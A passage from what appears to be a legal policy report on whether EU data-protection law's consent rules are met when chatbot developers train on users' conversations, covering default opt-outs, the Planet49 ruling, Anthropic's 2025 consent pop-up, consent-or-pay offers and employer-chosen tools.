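Opt-outs that were active by default reached 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. Lawenda calls the default kind *delegated consent*, a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. Archived files show that Shoptet's opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, apparently through a single software release. Without Shoptet's template, 0.84% of Czech sites would have had an opt-out, instead of 3.82%.

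The comparison is observational. Shopkeepers on IdoSell may differ from people who build a site with Squarespace, and Shoptet's owners had only weeks to notice the new setting before Lawenda collected the files in October. Among switches that owners turn on, the figure for Cloudflare is probably too low. Cloudflare's ready-made file blocks Common Crawl, the web archive from which Lawenda took the lists of sites, so sites that use the file tend to be missing from those lists. Cloudflare also lets customers block AI crawlers in its network, which leaves no trace in the file. Correcting for these problems could narrow the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

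IdoSell and Shoptet set defaults that favour refusal, unlike most cookie notices. These defaults protect owners who would object but would never find the setting, but they also record a refusal for owners who would be happy to let developers use their pages. A regulator that counted all these opt-outs as owners' decisions would make the same mistake as a company that counted every untouched switch as consent. Lawenda suggests asking owners during sign-up when the aim is to record an informed choice, and reporting default opt-outs separately from individual ones.

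Even news publishers, who have a commercial reason to pay attention, seem to be influenced by how easy an option is to choose. Zhu (2026), in *AI Data Commons*, found that after OpenAI named its training crawler in August 2023, publishers began to restrict training crawlers more than search crawlers, by about 18 percentage points. In July 2024 Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool to block a broad class of crawlers, and restrictions on search crawlers then caught up with those on training crawlers. Publishers who wanted to refuse training but stay visible in AI search may have blocked both types because they could do it with one click.

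### Why stated wishes and recorded choices differ

Two thirds of the German respondents said they did not want Meta to train on their data, yet few people appear to switch on protective settings. People may object but not know about the setting, fail to find it or never get round to it. Alternatively, because expressing disapproval in a survey takes no effort, many who do so may care too little to spend two minutes on a form. The studies of websites and cookie notices show that inaction is common, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations in the case of AI training.

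If ignorance or effort stops people from opting out, a consent rule that relies on an opt-out setting will record agreement from many who object. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten Meta users in Germany opted out, all of them from the 66% who did not want the training. Meta could then train on the data of the other 90%, even though 56 of every 90 of those people did not want it to. If people mostly overstate their objections in surveys, the mismatch would be smaller.

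Developers already hold records that could show how many users refuse AI training, but no large chatbot developer appears to have published the share who do. OpenAI must be able to identify users who opted out, because it excluded them from its published statistics on 1.8 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2024 to December 2025. Meta could presumably count objections, because it confirms each one in the app or by email, according to the Hamburg data protection authority.

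Anthropic may have the most informative records, because it moved from opt-in to opt-out, as Wheeler described. One could roughly estimate the effect of the default by comparing the share of users who had switched training on before the change with the share who left it on afterwards. The estimate would be rough because the new pop-up also made the question far more visible, and users who joined later may differ from earlier ones.

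A better test would show new and existing users one of several screens at random, such as a switch set to yes, a switch set to no, or two equal buttons with nothing selected. The developer running it would need to count everyone who saw the screen, including those who closed it or left, and check what people thought they had agreed to. The developer should also ask them again after some months, because a single answer about AI training lasts, whereas cookie notices ask repeatedly.

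The test should also measure how often the recorded answer differs from what the person wants. A few days later, researchers could explain the training and its consequences to a random sample of each group, ask them to decide again with no default, and compare the two answers. If a design produced 80% agreement, that figure would be weaker evidence of what people want if a third of those who agreed changed their minds than if almost none did.

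Such a test would not need many people. For a standard comparison of two percentages, the number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected consent rate and d is the smallest difference the test should detect, both as fractions. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a consent rate of about 50% and a difference of five percentage points, n is about 1,600 for each screen. A large chatbot developer could recruit that many users very quickly, and a regulator could run a smaller version on a mock service, as the French data protection authority did with cookie notices.

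## Unambiguous: what counts as saying yes

Of the four conditions for valid consent, unambiguity bears most directly on screen design because it concerns the act of agreeing. Article 4(11) of the GDPR sets the condition, and Recital 32, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, gives examples of acts that meet it. A person can agree in writing or out loud, tick a box on a website, or choose a technical setting. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

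The requirement that consent be unambiguous guards against mistaken yeses but not mistaken noes. A company that relies on consent must be able to show that each person agreed, but it never has to show that anyone refused, because without agreement it has no permission. A chatbot developer could therefore set its training switch to off by default and treat everyone who leaves it alone as having refused, although some of them would have agreed if asked.

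### The Planet49 judgment

The leading case on pre-selection is *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände — Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH*, usually known as *Planet49*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided it in 2019.

In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a prize lottery on a German website. Entrants typed their name and address on a page with two checkboxes. By ticking the first, which was empty, they agreed to receive offers from sponsors by post, phone, email or text message. A link opened a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link, and Planet49 would choose up to 30 of them for anyone who did not unsubscribe from enough. The second box, which was already ticked, allowed Planet49 to set cookies that followed the person across advertising partners' websites,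 so that a service called Remintrex could target advertising. People had to tick the first box to enter, but they could untick the second.

A federation of German consumer organisations sued Planet49. An appeal court in Frankfurt sided with the company on the second box, because it thought the text was clear enough and users would realise they could remove the tick. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether consent is valid when the user must untick a box to refuse.

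The CJEU held that a pre-ticked box cannot produce valid consent, relying heavily on the wording of the law. EU law had described consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes since 1995. The judges took this to mean active behaviour, which leaving a tick in place does not involve. Cookie law had also changed in 2009, from giving people a right to refuse cookies to requiring that they give consent. The GDPR, which took effect while the case was under way, was more explicit. It requires a clear affirmative action, and Recital 32 specifically excludes pre-ticked boxes.

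The judges also thought it would be impossible in practice to establish objectively whether someone who left a tick in place had agreed, because that person might not have read the text or even noticed the box. The German cookie experiment supports this view. About as many visitors submitted the notice with every box still ticked as with every box still empty, so an untouched tick is almost no evidence of what a person wants.

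Planet49 also argued that entrants had taken an active step by pressing the button to join the lottery. The CJEU rejected this because consent must relate specifically to the data use, and a company cannot infer it from an action with another purpose. The ruling matters for AI training because developers often place a training switch on the same screen as a button that accepts new terms.

The CJEU held that the rule on pre-ticked boxes applies to cookies whether or not they contain personal data, and that a website must tell users how long its cookies last and whether third parties can access them. It did not decide whether consent is freely given when entry depends on ticking the first box, because the German court had not asked whether Planet49 could require this.

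### What regulators accept as a yes

The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of national data protection regulators, interprets the condition in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who agreed on them also investigate companies and impose fines.

The Board accepts almost any gesture whose meaning is clear. Swiping a bar across the screen, waving at a camera or turning a phone clockwise can all express consent if the company has explained what the gesture means. Scrolling through a page never counts as consent, because the company cannot tell it apart from ordinary reading. Continuing to use a service does not count either. In one of the Board's examples, which comes close to AI training, a program asks during installation whether it may use non-anonymous crash reports to improve the software, and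 the user agrees by ticking an optional box marked "I consent".

The Board also says that consenting to a data use must be a separate act from accepting a contract or general terms. Within these limits, a company may design the consent process as it likes.

According to the Board's consent guidelines, people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. The Board expects companies to address this and mentions browser settings as one possibility, provided the settings separate the purposes and name the controllers. It also accepts that a request may have to interrupt people somewhat if a less disruptive one would leave their answer unclear.

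The *Planet49* test requires active behaviour "with a view to giving" consent, but many people in the cookie experiments said they had clicked out of habit or because the notice was distracting them. Read literally, the CJEU's words would invalidate many of these clicks. However, a company cannot see why someone clicked, and the CJEU itself was concerned with what one can establish objectively. A regulator can examine the screen and the recorded action much more easily than the motive, so a thoughtless click on a fair screen will probably pass as consent.

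The standard is higher for sensitive data. People often tell chatbots about their health, and a developer that relies on consent to use this information under Article 9 needs *explicit* consent, which the Board reads as an express statement. The Board gives the example of a screen with "Yes" and "No" boxes and a sentence stating that the person consents. It would not accept "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", since a person can understand this without agreeing to it. The developer can also ask for confirmation, for instance by having the person reply "I agree" to an email and then enter a code from a text message. Turning on a ChatGPT switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" may be a clear affirmative act, but it seems weak as an express statement about health data because the label doesn't mention health data.

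### Steering beyond the pre-ticked box

The Board dealt with steering more directly in its guidelines on deceptive design patterns in social media interfaces, finalised in February 2023. It objects to making the most intrusive setting the default, styling a screen so that people overlook the protective option, and making that option take more steps than necessary. It also objects to emotional pressure and to asking repeatedly until people give in. These objections rest largely on the GDPR's duty to treat people fairly, which applies whatever the legal basis. They can therefore apply to an AI developer that relies on legitimate interest, whereas the ban on pre-ticked boxes concerns consent.

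Regulators agree less about what makes a cookie notice unlawful. A task force of the Board's members reported in January 2023 that the vast majority of authorities considered a notice invalid if it offered an "accept" button but no way to refuse on the same page. A few disagreed because cookie law does not explicitly require a refuse button. The task force declined to set a general standard for colour and contrast, leaving them to be assessed case by case.

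The French data protection authority has enforced the rules with large fines. In January 2022 it announced fines against Google and Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the online fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Part of Google's fine was for its account-creation screens, where the authority found that Google had steered people towards cookies for personalised advertising and had not clearly explained that using its services required accepting advertising cookies of some kind. The rest was for placing advertisements among people's emails in Gmail without their consent.

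Shein's main offence was ignoring visitors' choices. Its website set advertising cookies before visitors had chosen, and kept setting and reading cookies after they clicked to refuse. The authority also found the information in its notices incomplete. An inspector can detect this kind of breach by opening the site, refusing cookies and checking what the browser stores. Outsiders can't check as easily whether an AI developer trained on a chat after the user refused, so a regulator would need access to the developer's records.

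### Which of the measured designs are lawful

The cookie studies measured the effects of most of the design features that regulators have considered. The table shows their results alongside the legal position when a company relies on consent.

| Design feature | Measured effect | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | 83.55% accepted with ticked boxes and 0.16% with empty ones, among people who accepted or refused everything | Forbidden by *Planet49* |
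| Highlighted "accept" button | Acceptance of 79% instead of 72% in Germany, among people who clicked; no detectable effect in France | Discouraged in guidance and judged case by case |
| Hidden refusal | Refusals fell by between half and three quarters | Discouraged in guidance; most regulators treat it as a breach |
| Number of options | More detail on the first page cut acceptance by 9 to 20 percentage points | Largely open, but separate purposes need separate choices |
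| Position | 37.1% clicked on a box in the corner and 2.9% on a bar at the top, counting both answers | Left open |
| Wording | Little effect in the explanatory text; naming tracking on the buttons raised the share who refused or customised from 17% to 47% | Must be clear and plain; guidance discourages emotional pressure; otherwise open |
| Repeated asking | Not measured directly; half of those who accepted in France cited habit | Discouraged in guidance |

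Preselecting "yes" has by far the largest measured effect of any design feature, and it is also the feature the law most clearly forbids. A consent rule for AI training that only applied *Planet49* would therefore remove the strongest known way of manufacturing agreement, including switches already set to yes.

Lawful designs still produce very different results. On the German shopping site, most people who clicked on a notice with two plain buttons accepted, but almost nobody accepted everything when the boxes were empty. Neither design pre-selected anything, and people had to act to agree. Their acceptance rates differ by about 72 percentage points, close to the 83-point difference between ticked and empty boxes. The two rates count slightly different groups, because some people on the notice with boxes accepted only certain categories. A single "accept" button for several purposes might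 not be specific enough, but a developer that asked only about AI training would find one easier to defend.

So an AI developer could put a switch in the settings menu, initially off, or show every user two equal buttons at the next login. Either could produce an unambiguous yes. Very few people would probably turn on the switch, judging by how rarely website owners turned on an AI opt-out themselves, while a majority might agree if shown the buttons. The requirement of an unambiguous yes gives a regulator no reason to prefer either design, so a developer that wants data can choose the two buttons.

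A developer can also influence the answer through a button's wording. The French labels that mentioned tracking led far more people to refuse or customise, although the plain labels were lawful too. Replacing "Accept" with "Let us train on my chats" might have a similar effect. Clicking either button is a clear affirmative act, but someone who reads nothing else would know what they are agreeing to only with the second label.

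### The 2025 screen for Claude users

Anthropic's 2025 change to Claude's consumer terms shows how these rules apply to a real request for consent to AI training. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in effect from June 2024, the earlier opt-in rule had two exceptions: chats that the company's safety review had flagged and chats that users had reported.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that users could choose whether to allow the company to train on their data, which it said would make Claude more capable and strengthen its safeguards. Existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". According to The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, the pop-up had a big black "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a sentence about allowing Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions, with a switch that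 was already on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* adds that the "Not now" button, which postponed the decision, was faint.

A user who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch accepted the new terms and allowed training in one click. The same click let Anthropic keep new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. A user who wanted the terms but not the training had to notice the switch and turn it off first.

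In Anthropic's favour, it put the question to every existing user instead of leaving the switch in a settings menu. It also emailed users, as Wheeler notes, gave them several weeks to decide and let them change the setting later. The Decoder itself contrasts the pop-up with OpenAI's approach of quietly making training the default from the start. Users who read the small print learned what the switch did, and they could turn it off with one click.

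If Anthropic needed consent under the GDPR, these points would not make consent obtained through this screen valid. A switch set to on works like a pre-ticked box, because the user has to change it to refuse. The Frankfurt court had relied on users' ability to notice and remove the tick, and the CJEU still ruled against Planet49. Pressing "Accept" would not solve this, just as entrants' pressing the lottery button did not make their consent valid. The click would also be invalid under the Board's separate rule that consent cannot be obtained through the same motion as accepting general terms.

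The Decoder reached a similar conclusion and expected regulators to take an interest. But its argument depends on Anthropic having relied on consent. If the company relied on legitimate interest, *Planet49* does not apply directly, and the switch would be a way to object.

### Which legal basis Anthropic names

The August 2025 announcement names no legal basis. Its references to choosing and allowing suggest consent, as does Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?*, which lists chats among the training data "if you choose to allow" it. But under the privacy policy in force from July 2026, Anthropic may train on what users type and what Claude replies unless users opt out in their account settings.

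For European users, the policy's table of purposes and legal bases is more informative. In the June 2024 version, Anthropic already gave legitimate interests as its basis for removing identifying details from personal data and training models on the result, even though it then trained on ordinary chats only with the user's explicit opt-in. The opt-in was a promise in Anthropic's policy, and the company could replace it with an opt-out without changing the legal basis it had named.

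The tables for 2026 are available through ConductAtlas, a service that compares versions of companies' policies. In the January version, the row that appears to cover model training gives two legal bases, "Consent (when users submit Feedback)" and legitimate interests. The comparison omits the row's heading, but the row follows one that expressly excludes model training and a reference to the data Anthropic uses to train its models. On this reading, consent covered conversations that people rated with a thumbs up or down, and legitimate interests covered other chats.

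The same was probably true when the pop-up appeared. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the January 2026 revision as two minor updates, neither of which concerned the basis for training. Wheeler also found a reference to "legitimate interest" in Anthropic's material on the 2025 change. Anthropic's explanation of people's rights over training data mentions the right to object, which under the GDPR applies when processing is based on legitimate interest, not consent.

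Anthropic therefore probably did not ask its European users for consent in the GDPR's sense in 2025, although it showed them a screen that looked like a request for it. The pre-set switch did not by itself make the training unlawful. Whether Anthropic could rely on legitimate interest is a separate question. The Board's objections to intrusive defaults and to styling that hides the protective option are still relevant to whether Anthropic treated people fairly. The Board also considers it unfair for a company to tell people it relies on consent when it uses another legal basis. Anthropic did not claim to rely on consent, since it spoke of choosing and allowing, but few users would notice the difference.

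### What has changed since

The pop-up was a one-time event for existing users, but they can still opt out. Anthropic does not train on incognito conversations, even if the user leaves the switch on. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into a chat.

Anthropic's statement of its legal basis for training has become less clear. Anthropic says the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 added clarity about its legal bases, but according to ConductAtlas' comparison, the row on training no longer includes the words "when users submit Feedback". The row now lists "Consent" and legitimate interests without specifying which applies to which data. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that users kept their control over training and that the controller for Europe is Anthropic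 Ireland, based in Dublin.

Anthropic may have dropped the qualification because the row now also covers data from participants in its research studies, who would normally have agreed to take part. Ordinary chats would then still fall under legitimate interests. The policy's new example of withdrawing consent fits this explanation, since it describes disconnecting a health app, not turning off training. Anthropic may instead now treat the training switch itself as a form of consent, at least for some users.

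The difference matters most for people in Europe who pressed "Accept" in 2025 and have not touched the switch since. If Anthropic relies on legitimate interest, it may use their new chats until they object, as long as its interest outweighs theirs. If it relies on consent, it has no valid permission from them, because they have never done anything the CJEU would recognise as saying yes. To get valid consent, Anthropic would have to ask about training separately from its terms, with nothing selected in advance.

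## Freely given: pressure, bundling and payment

A company could ask about AI training on a separate screen, with nothing selected in advance, and charge €10 a month to everyone who says no. Clicking "yes" would be unambiguous, but the consent could still be invalid because the GDPR also requires it to be freely given.

Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, a court or regulator judging whether consent is freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a company provides a service only to people who agree to a data use that the service does not need. Recital 42 requires a genuine choice, which people can refuse or later withdraw without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent is generally not a valid legal basis when there is a clear imbalance of power between the person and the controller. The same recital presumes that consent is not free if a company asks for a single answer to several data uses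 that it could reasonably separate.

A company has to pass all of these tests. If it offers a version of the service without the data use, it may satisfy Article 7(4) but still fail another test because that version costs too much.

### Pressure and steering

Pressure makes people worse off if they refuse consent, for example by charging them a monthly fee. Steering changes only how the choice looks. A pre-ticked box is steering because anyone who notices it can untick it and lose nothing. Clearer information can correct steering, but it does not remove a fee for refusing.

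Steering people toward consent can be hard to distinguish from penalizing them for refusing. Moving "reject all" to a second page is mainly steering, although the extra click is a small penalty. People can also expect a penalty that does not exist, as did the visitors to the German shopping site who thought they would lose access if they declined cookies.

Pressure can produce very high consent rates without misleading anyone. Suppose 60 of 100 chatbot users object to training on their data, and five of those 60 would pay €10 a month to avoid it. If refusing is free and everyone follows their preference, 40 agree. If refusing costs €10 a month, 95 agree, although nobody has changed their mind about training.

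Figures from news websites suggest a similar effect. According to noyb, 99.9% of users agree to online tracking when the alternative is to pay, but only 1% to 7% say they want it when asked openly. noyb campaigns against these offers, and its comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the fee, because many people will allow tracking they do not want. In the French cookie experiment, 83% accepted when refusing was free and equally easy. From that level, a fee could add at most 17 percentage points. Still, at 99.9% almost nobody refuses, and no fair screen in the cookie experiments came close to that rate.

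### The 2023 judgment on Facebook

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* is the CJEU's main ruling on whether people can freely consent to data use by a company that dominates its market. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had objected to how Meta combined people's Facebook activity with data about them from other websites and apps.

In July 2023 the CJEU held that a company's dominant position does not by itself invalidate consent, but is an important factor because users of a dominant network may be unable to refuse without detriment. The company has to prove that their consent was free. The court also said that users must be able to refuse unnecessary data uses individually without giving up the whole network, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

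The judgment does not explain when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate. In November 2023 Meta began offering EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription without ads. Lawyers call this *consent or pay*. Meta's *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) argues that the CJEU had already declared that a dominant company can obtain valid consent this way.

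### What the Board said about consent or pay

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reads the judgment more narrowly. Its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) acknowledges that the CJEU did not prohibit such offers in principle, but concludes that large online platforms will usually fail to get valid consent if they let people choose only between agreeing to behavioural advertising and paying.

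The Board is mainly concerned about people who will neither consent nor pay. They lose the service, which may be where their friends are, where they look for work or where other parents arrange children's activities. They cannot easily persuade their contacts to move to another platform, and may lose years of messages, photographs and followers. The Board is especially wary of companies that attract a large audience with a free service and introduce a fee later.

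People who pay should get a version with essentially the same features. The company may remove a feature only if it cannot provide that feature without the data use the person refused. It also cannot defend its offer by pointing to a competitor that does not track people, because people's freedom to choose would then depend on what other companies sold.

The Board sets no maximum fee. A company has to assess and document whether charging is appropriate and whether the amount would push people into agreeing. Regulators can review that assessment. The Board also urges platforms to consider a third option, a free version with ads that use little or no personal data, such as ads based on topics the user picks from a list. Platforms need not offer anything free of charge, but this option makes it much easier to prove that consent was freely given.

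The opinion covers only large platforms and behavioural advertising. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta is challenging it in court. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* reported that the EDPB had promised broader guidance on consent or pay, but the EDPB's list of consent documents, *Consent*, included no such guidance as of June 2026.

### Decisions since the opinion

The European Commission has acted against Meta's offer under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places extra duties on very large platforms known as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must get consent before it combines personal data from different services, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because making users choose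 between consenting and paying did not meet this requirement.

The fine does not settle what the GDPR requires of companies that are not gatekeepers. Meta has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, arguing among other things that the Commission misinterpreted an earlier EU judgment, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025).

Meta added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, complained that this option appeared late in the process and that Meta described it in unclear, non-neutral language. If so, Meta had reduced the pressure but was still steering people away from the new option. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that from January 2026 Meta would let users choose between fully personalised ads and a version that uses less of their data.

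In an Austrian case about bundling, the newspaper *Der Standard* asked readers either to accept all tracking or to pay for a subscription, which by 2025 cost €9.90 a month. The newspaper argued that it could not let readers choose between individual purposes because its free version depended on tracking and statistics to sell advertising (Euronews, 2025). In August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument and held that readers must be able to accept some purposes and refuse others. According to *Publishers see 'consent or pay' question left unresolved in Austrian court ruling* (Brandstätter, 2025), the court did not decide whether "consent or pay" is generally valid, but said it was not inherently unlawful. The court allowed a further appeal, which noyb expects to reach the CJEU.

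In 2015 Facebook's registration page said the service "is and remains free", and a German consumer federation sued. On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed that giving data for commercial use can be a form of payment under consumer law. The court's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarises her proposal. Under it, companies could still offer services in exchange for data, but could call them free only if they used the data solely to provide the service or meet legal obligations. The proposal does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

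Medina's view concerns a different question from the Board's statement that personal data are not a tradeable commodity, though the two fit together awkwardly. Data can have economic value to a company, and so count as payment in an advertisement, even if the person did not freely consent to hand them over. If the CJEU agrees with Medina, a chatbot developer that made training compulsory on its unpaid plan would probably have to stop advertising that plan as free in the EU. The ruling alone would not determine whether the training was lawful under the GDPR.

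Consent may already be compulsory for some AI training. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, draft guidelines that the Commission and the Board published in October 2025 require gatekeepers to get specific, separate consent before combining data across services to train AI, and do not let them rely on legitimate interest instead. In March the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year. The rule would not cover a developer that trained only on conversations with its own chatbot, because that developer would not be combining data across services.

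### Paying to avoid training

The Board wrote about advertising, but a chatbot developer could make a similar offer. In the 2024 paper *Giving yourself away for training?*, Amaxopoulou considers a company that lets people either pay for a version with more privacy or use a free version and consent to training. Amaxopoulou draws on the Board's opinion to question whether the free users' consent would be valid.

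If users had to pay for a subscription or allow training on their chats, there would be a fairly strong case that their consent was invalid. Training is not necessary to answer a user's questions, since ChatGPT works the same way when the training setting is off. Someone who could not afford the subscription would have to agree or lose the tool. They may also have spent a year building projects and saved preferences that they could not easily take elsewhere.

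A developer's best reply would start with the fact that chatbots cost money to run, because every answer uses computing power. The Board accepts that companies need not give their services away, and the CJEU expressly mentioned a fee. A chatbot is also easier to leave than a social network, because it works just as well when the user's friends use a different one. Much of the Board's argument about detriment depends on people being unable to take their social or professional circles with them. A regulator might therefore accept a modest fee from a small chatbot developer even if it would reject the same fee from Facebook.

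This reply shows that a fee is not automatically unlawful. Competition gives the developer only limited help, however, because the Board does not accept a rival's product as the equivalent alternative and the market is concentrated. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites estimates from January 2026 that ChatGPT received 64.5% of worldwide web traffic to AI chatbots and Gemini 21.5%.

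The cost argument is also stronger for advertising than for training. An ad-free subscription replaces the money the company would have earned by showing that person ads. When one person refuses training, the developer loses a tiny part of its training data, and answering that person's questions costs the same as before. A fee of €10 a month would therefore be hard to justify as compensation for the refusal. The developer could say the fee covers computing, but it would then have to explain why people who agree to training get the same computing for free.

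Paid plans often include a better model or higher usage limits as well. The Board advises caution about adding features to the paid alternative, because the two versions must remain genuinely equivalent. A person who wants the basic chatbot without having their data used for training should not have to buy a more powerful one.

The main consumer chatbots do not currently fit Amaxopoulou's scenario. Christakis found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let people refuse training without paying, and that paying for an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription does not switch training off. If a developer started charging people to refuse, existing law would require it to prove that those people had a real choice, which would be harder for a dominant developer. No ruling has settled when such a fee is necessary, how much would be appropriate, or whether regulators should apply the Board's opinion to chatbots.

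### Losing chat history

A service can penalize people for refusing without charging them money. Christakis compared the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. Gemini had the clearest penalty, because people who turned off Keep Activity lost their chat history. Google's explanation from May 2026 still described this arrangement. Someone who wants to return to last week's conversation about a medical problem therefore has to leave Keep Activity on, which also permits training.

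If Google needed consent to train on these chats, it would struggle to show that consent given through this switch was freely given. Storing conversations for the user and training a model on them are different purposes, so Recital 43 points towards separate choices. A chatbot can also display a past conversation without training on it. ChatGPT keeps the history of people who refuse training, which makes it difficult to argue that refusing has to mean losing history.

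The GDPR does not say how large a loss must be to count as detriment, and the Board's detailed guidance concerns people losing access to an entire platform. Gemini still answers questions without Keep Activity, and some people never look at old chats. Others use the history as a notebook and would lose much of the product's value. The rules on freely given consent do not currently apply to Google's training on typed chats in the EU and the UK, because Google relies on legitimate interests for that use.

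Anthropic ties Claude's training choice to storage. In February 2026 it still kept chats for up to five years instead of 30 days if training was on, unless the user deleted them. This puts no pressure on people to agree, since those who refuse get the shorter storage period and keep their history. But someone willing to contribute to training for a few months cannot do so without also agreeing to the longer storage period. Whether the GDPR requires a separate choice about storage depends on why Anthropic keeps the chats. If it keeps them only for training, storage is arguably part of the same purpose, though Anthropic would still have to justify five years. If it also uses them for something else, that use may need its own consent.

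Christakis found that rating a reply from xAI's Grok can override a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. The same can happen with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the problem affects at least four of the five chatbots. People who want their opt-out to hold have to stop rating replies, which is a small burden. The stronger objection is that rating an answer and donating a conversation are separate acts. A consent rule would probably require the developer to ask about training when the person clicks to rate a reply, and to accept the rating even if the person refuses.

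### Extra features for people who agree

A developer could reward people who agree, for example with 50 extra messages a day, instead of charging people who refuse. This sounds less coercive than a penalty because people who refuse keep the ordinary service. But the same difference can look like a reward or a penalty depending on the starting point. If everyone used to get 100 messages a day and people who refuse now get 50, the developer has taken something away from them, even if it calls the other 50 a reward.

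The Board's 2020 consent guidelines do not forbid all incentives, but the company has to show that consent was still free. The opinion on consent or pay adds a useful test, which is whether a feature depends on the data use the person refused. A feature that adapts to a person's writing style may need to process their past messages, so a company can reasonably withhold it from someone who refuses that processing. But adapting to one person is a different purpose from training a model for everyone. Extra messages do not depend on training, so withholding them from people who refuse training is a way of rewarding those who agree.

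A small reward for a new, optional feature will probably pass the "freely given" test, particularly if the ordinary service remains good. Removing an important feature that people already use and returning it only to those who agree will probably fail. The law does not specify the point between these cases at which a reward becomes too large to refuse. That point may also differ between people, since a student who cannot afford a subscription has more reason to trade data for extra messages than someone whose employer pays for one.

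### Tools chosen by an employer

Employees who worry about annoying a manager may agree to requests they would otherwise refuse. The Board therefore treats employment as a standard example of unequal power, and accepts consent only in exceptional circumstances, when the employer can prove that refusing has no adverse consequences. Its 2020 guidelines give the example of a film crew in an office, where employees can consent to appear in the film if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends.

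Suppose a law firm tells its staff to draft letters with a particular chatbot. If the firm has a business account, the developer will usually leave training off unless the firm turns it on. If the firm turns it on, that is not consent from its employees or from the clients they write about. The firm could ask each employee for consent, but it would have to give those who refused an equally good tool and make sure that refusing did not affect their job. A setting that managers cannot see would help to prove that employees could refuse without consequences.

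It is less clear whether consent is freely given when the firm has no business account and staff have to sign up as consumers. The developer then asks the employee for consent directly. Recital 43 refers to an imbalance between the person and the controller, which here is the developer, and the developer has no power over the employee's job. If refusing training takes one click and has no drawbacks, the employee can probably refuse freely. If refusing means losing the chat history that the work depends on, the employee has much less choice than a person who can stop using the service.

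The Board considers how far people rely on a service when it assesses an imbalance of power. This suggests that an employee's consent may be invalid if their employer requires them to have an account, even though the employer created the dependence. Neither the 2023 judgment nor the Board's opinion deals with such a case. The developer may not know about the employer's requirement, but if it relied on consent, it would have to prove that the employee was free to refuse.

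## Informed, specific and open to withdrawal

A person who is free to refuse may still agree to something they do not understand. The GDPR also requires consent to be *informed*, so that the person knows who wants the data and what for, and *specific* to the purposes the company has named. People can withdraw their consent at any time, but it is hard for a developer to act on a withdrawal after training a model on their data.

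### What a person would need to know

The EDPB lists what a company must tell people before they consent: who the controller is, the purpose of each use, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Where relevant, the company must also mention automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries with weaker protection. It may put details behind a link. But if the purpose appears only there, the company will struggle to show that people who never opened the link gave informed consent.

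A chatbot developer could cover most of this list by giving its name and adding, "We will use your chats to train our language models. You can withdraw your consent at any time." A reader would still not know exactly which data the developer meant. In ChatGPT, for example, voice mode and the coding tool Codex have their own training settings, according to OpenAI. The reader might also assume that no human would see the chats and that they would be used to train only one model. Google also uses Gemini chats for other machine-learning technologies, and its human reviewers include people who work for outside companies. It keeps the chats they review for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

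The person would also need to know that a model may memorise a passage and repeat it to a stranger, and that the developer may be unable to remove it. *AI and GDPR*, guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, says companies must tell people when a model may memorise their data. The EDPB's minimum list does not mention memorisation, human readers or storage periods, although the Board accepts that some situations call for more information. AI training is probably one of them. Someone deciding whether to share a medical question is likely to care more about who may read it than about the developer's registered name.

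Even a well-informed user cannot consent on behalf of the other people in a conversation. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) lists group consent among the issues that a meaningful consent request must address for AI features in private messaging.

### Naming the purpose of a general model

For consent to be specific, the EDPB expects a company to decide on its purpose before it asks, offer a separate choice for each purpose, and explain which data each one involves. This stops the company from gradually widening its use of the data. In the Board's example, a cable network has consent to use people's viewing habits to suggest films. If it later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertising, it needs new consent.

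The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary for companies, gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague. "To improve our services" is similarly vague, because a person cannot tell whether it covers correcting a fault in the app, training a new model or developing a product that nobody has thought of yet.

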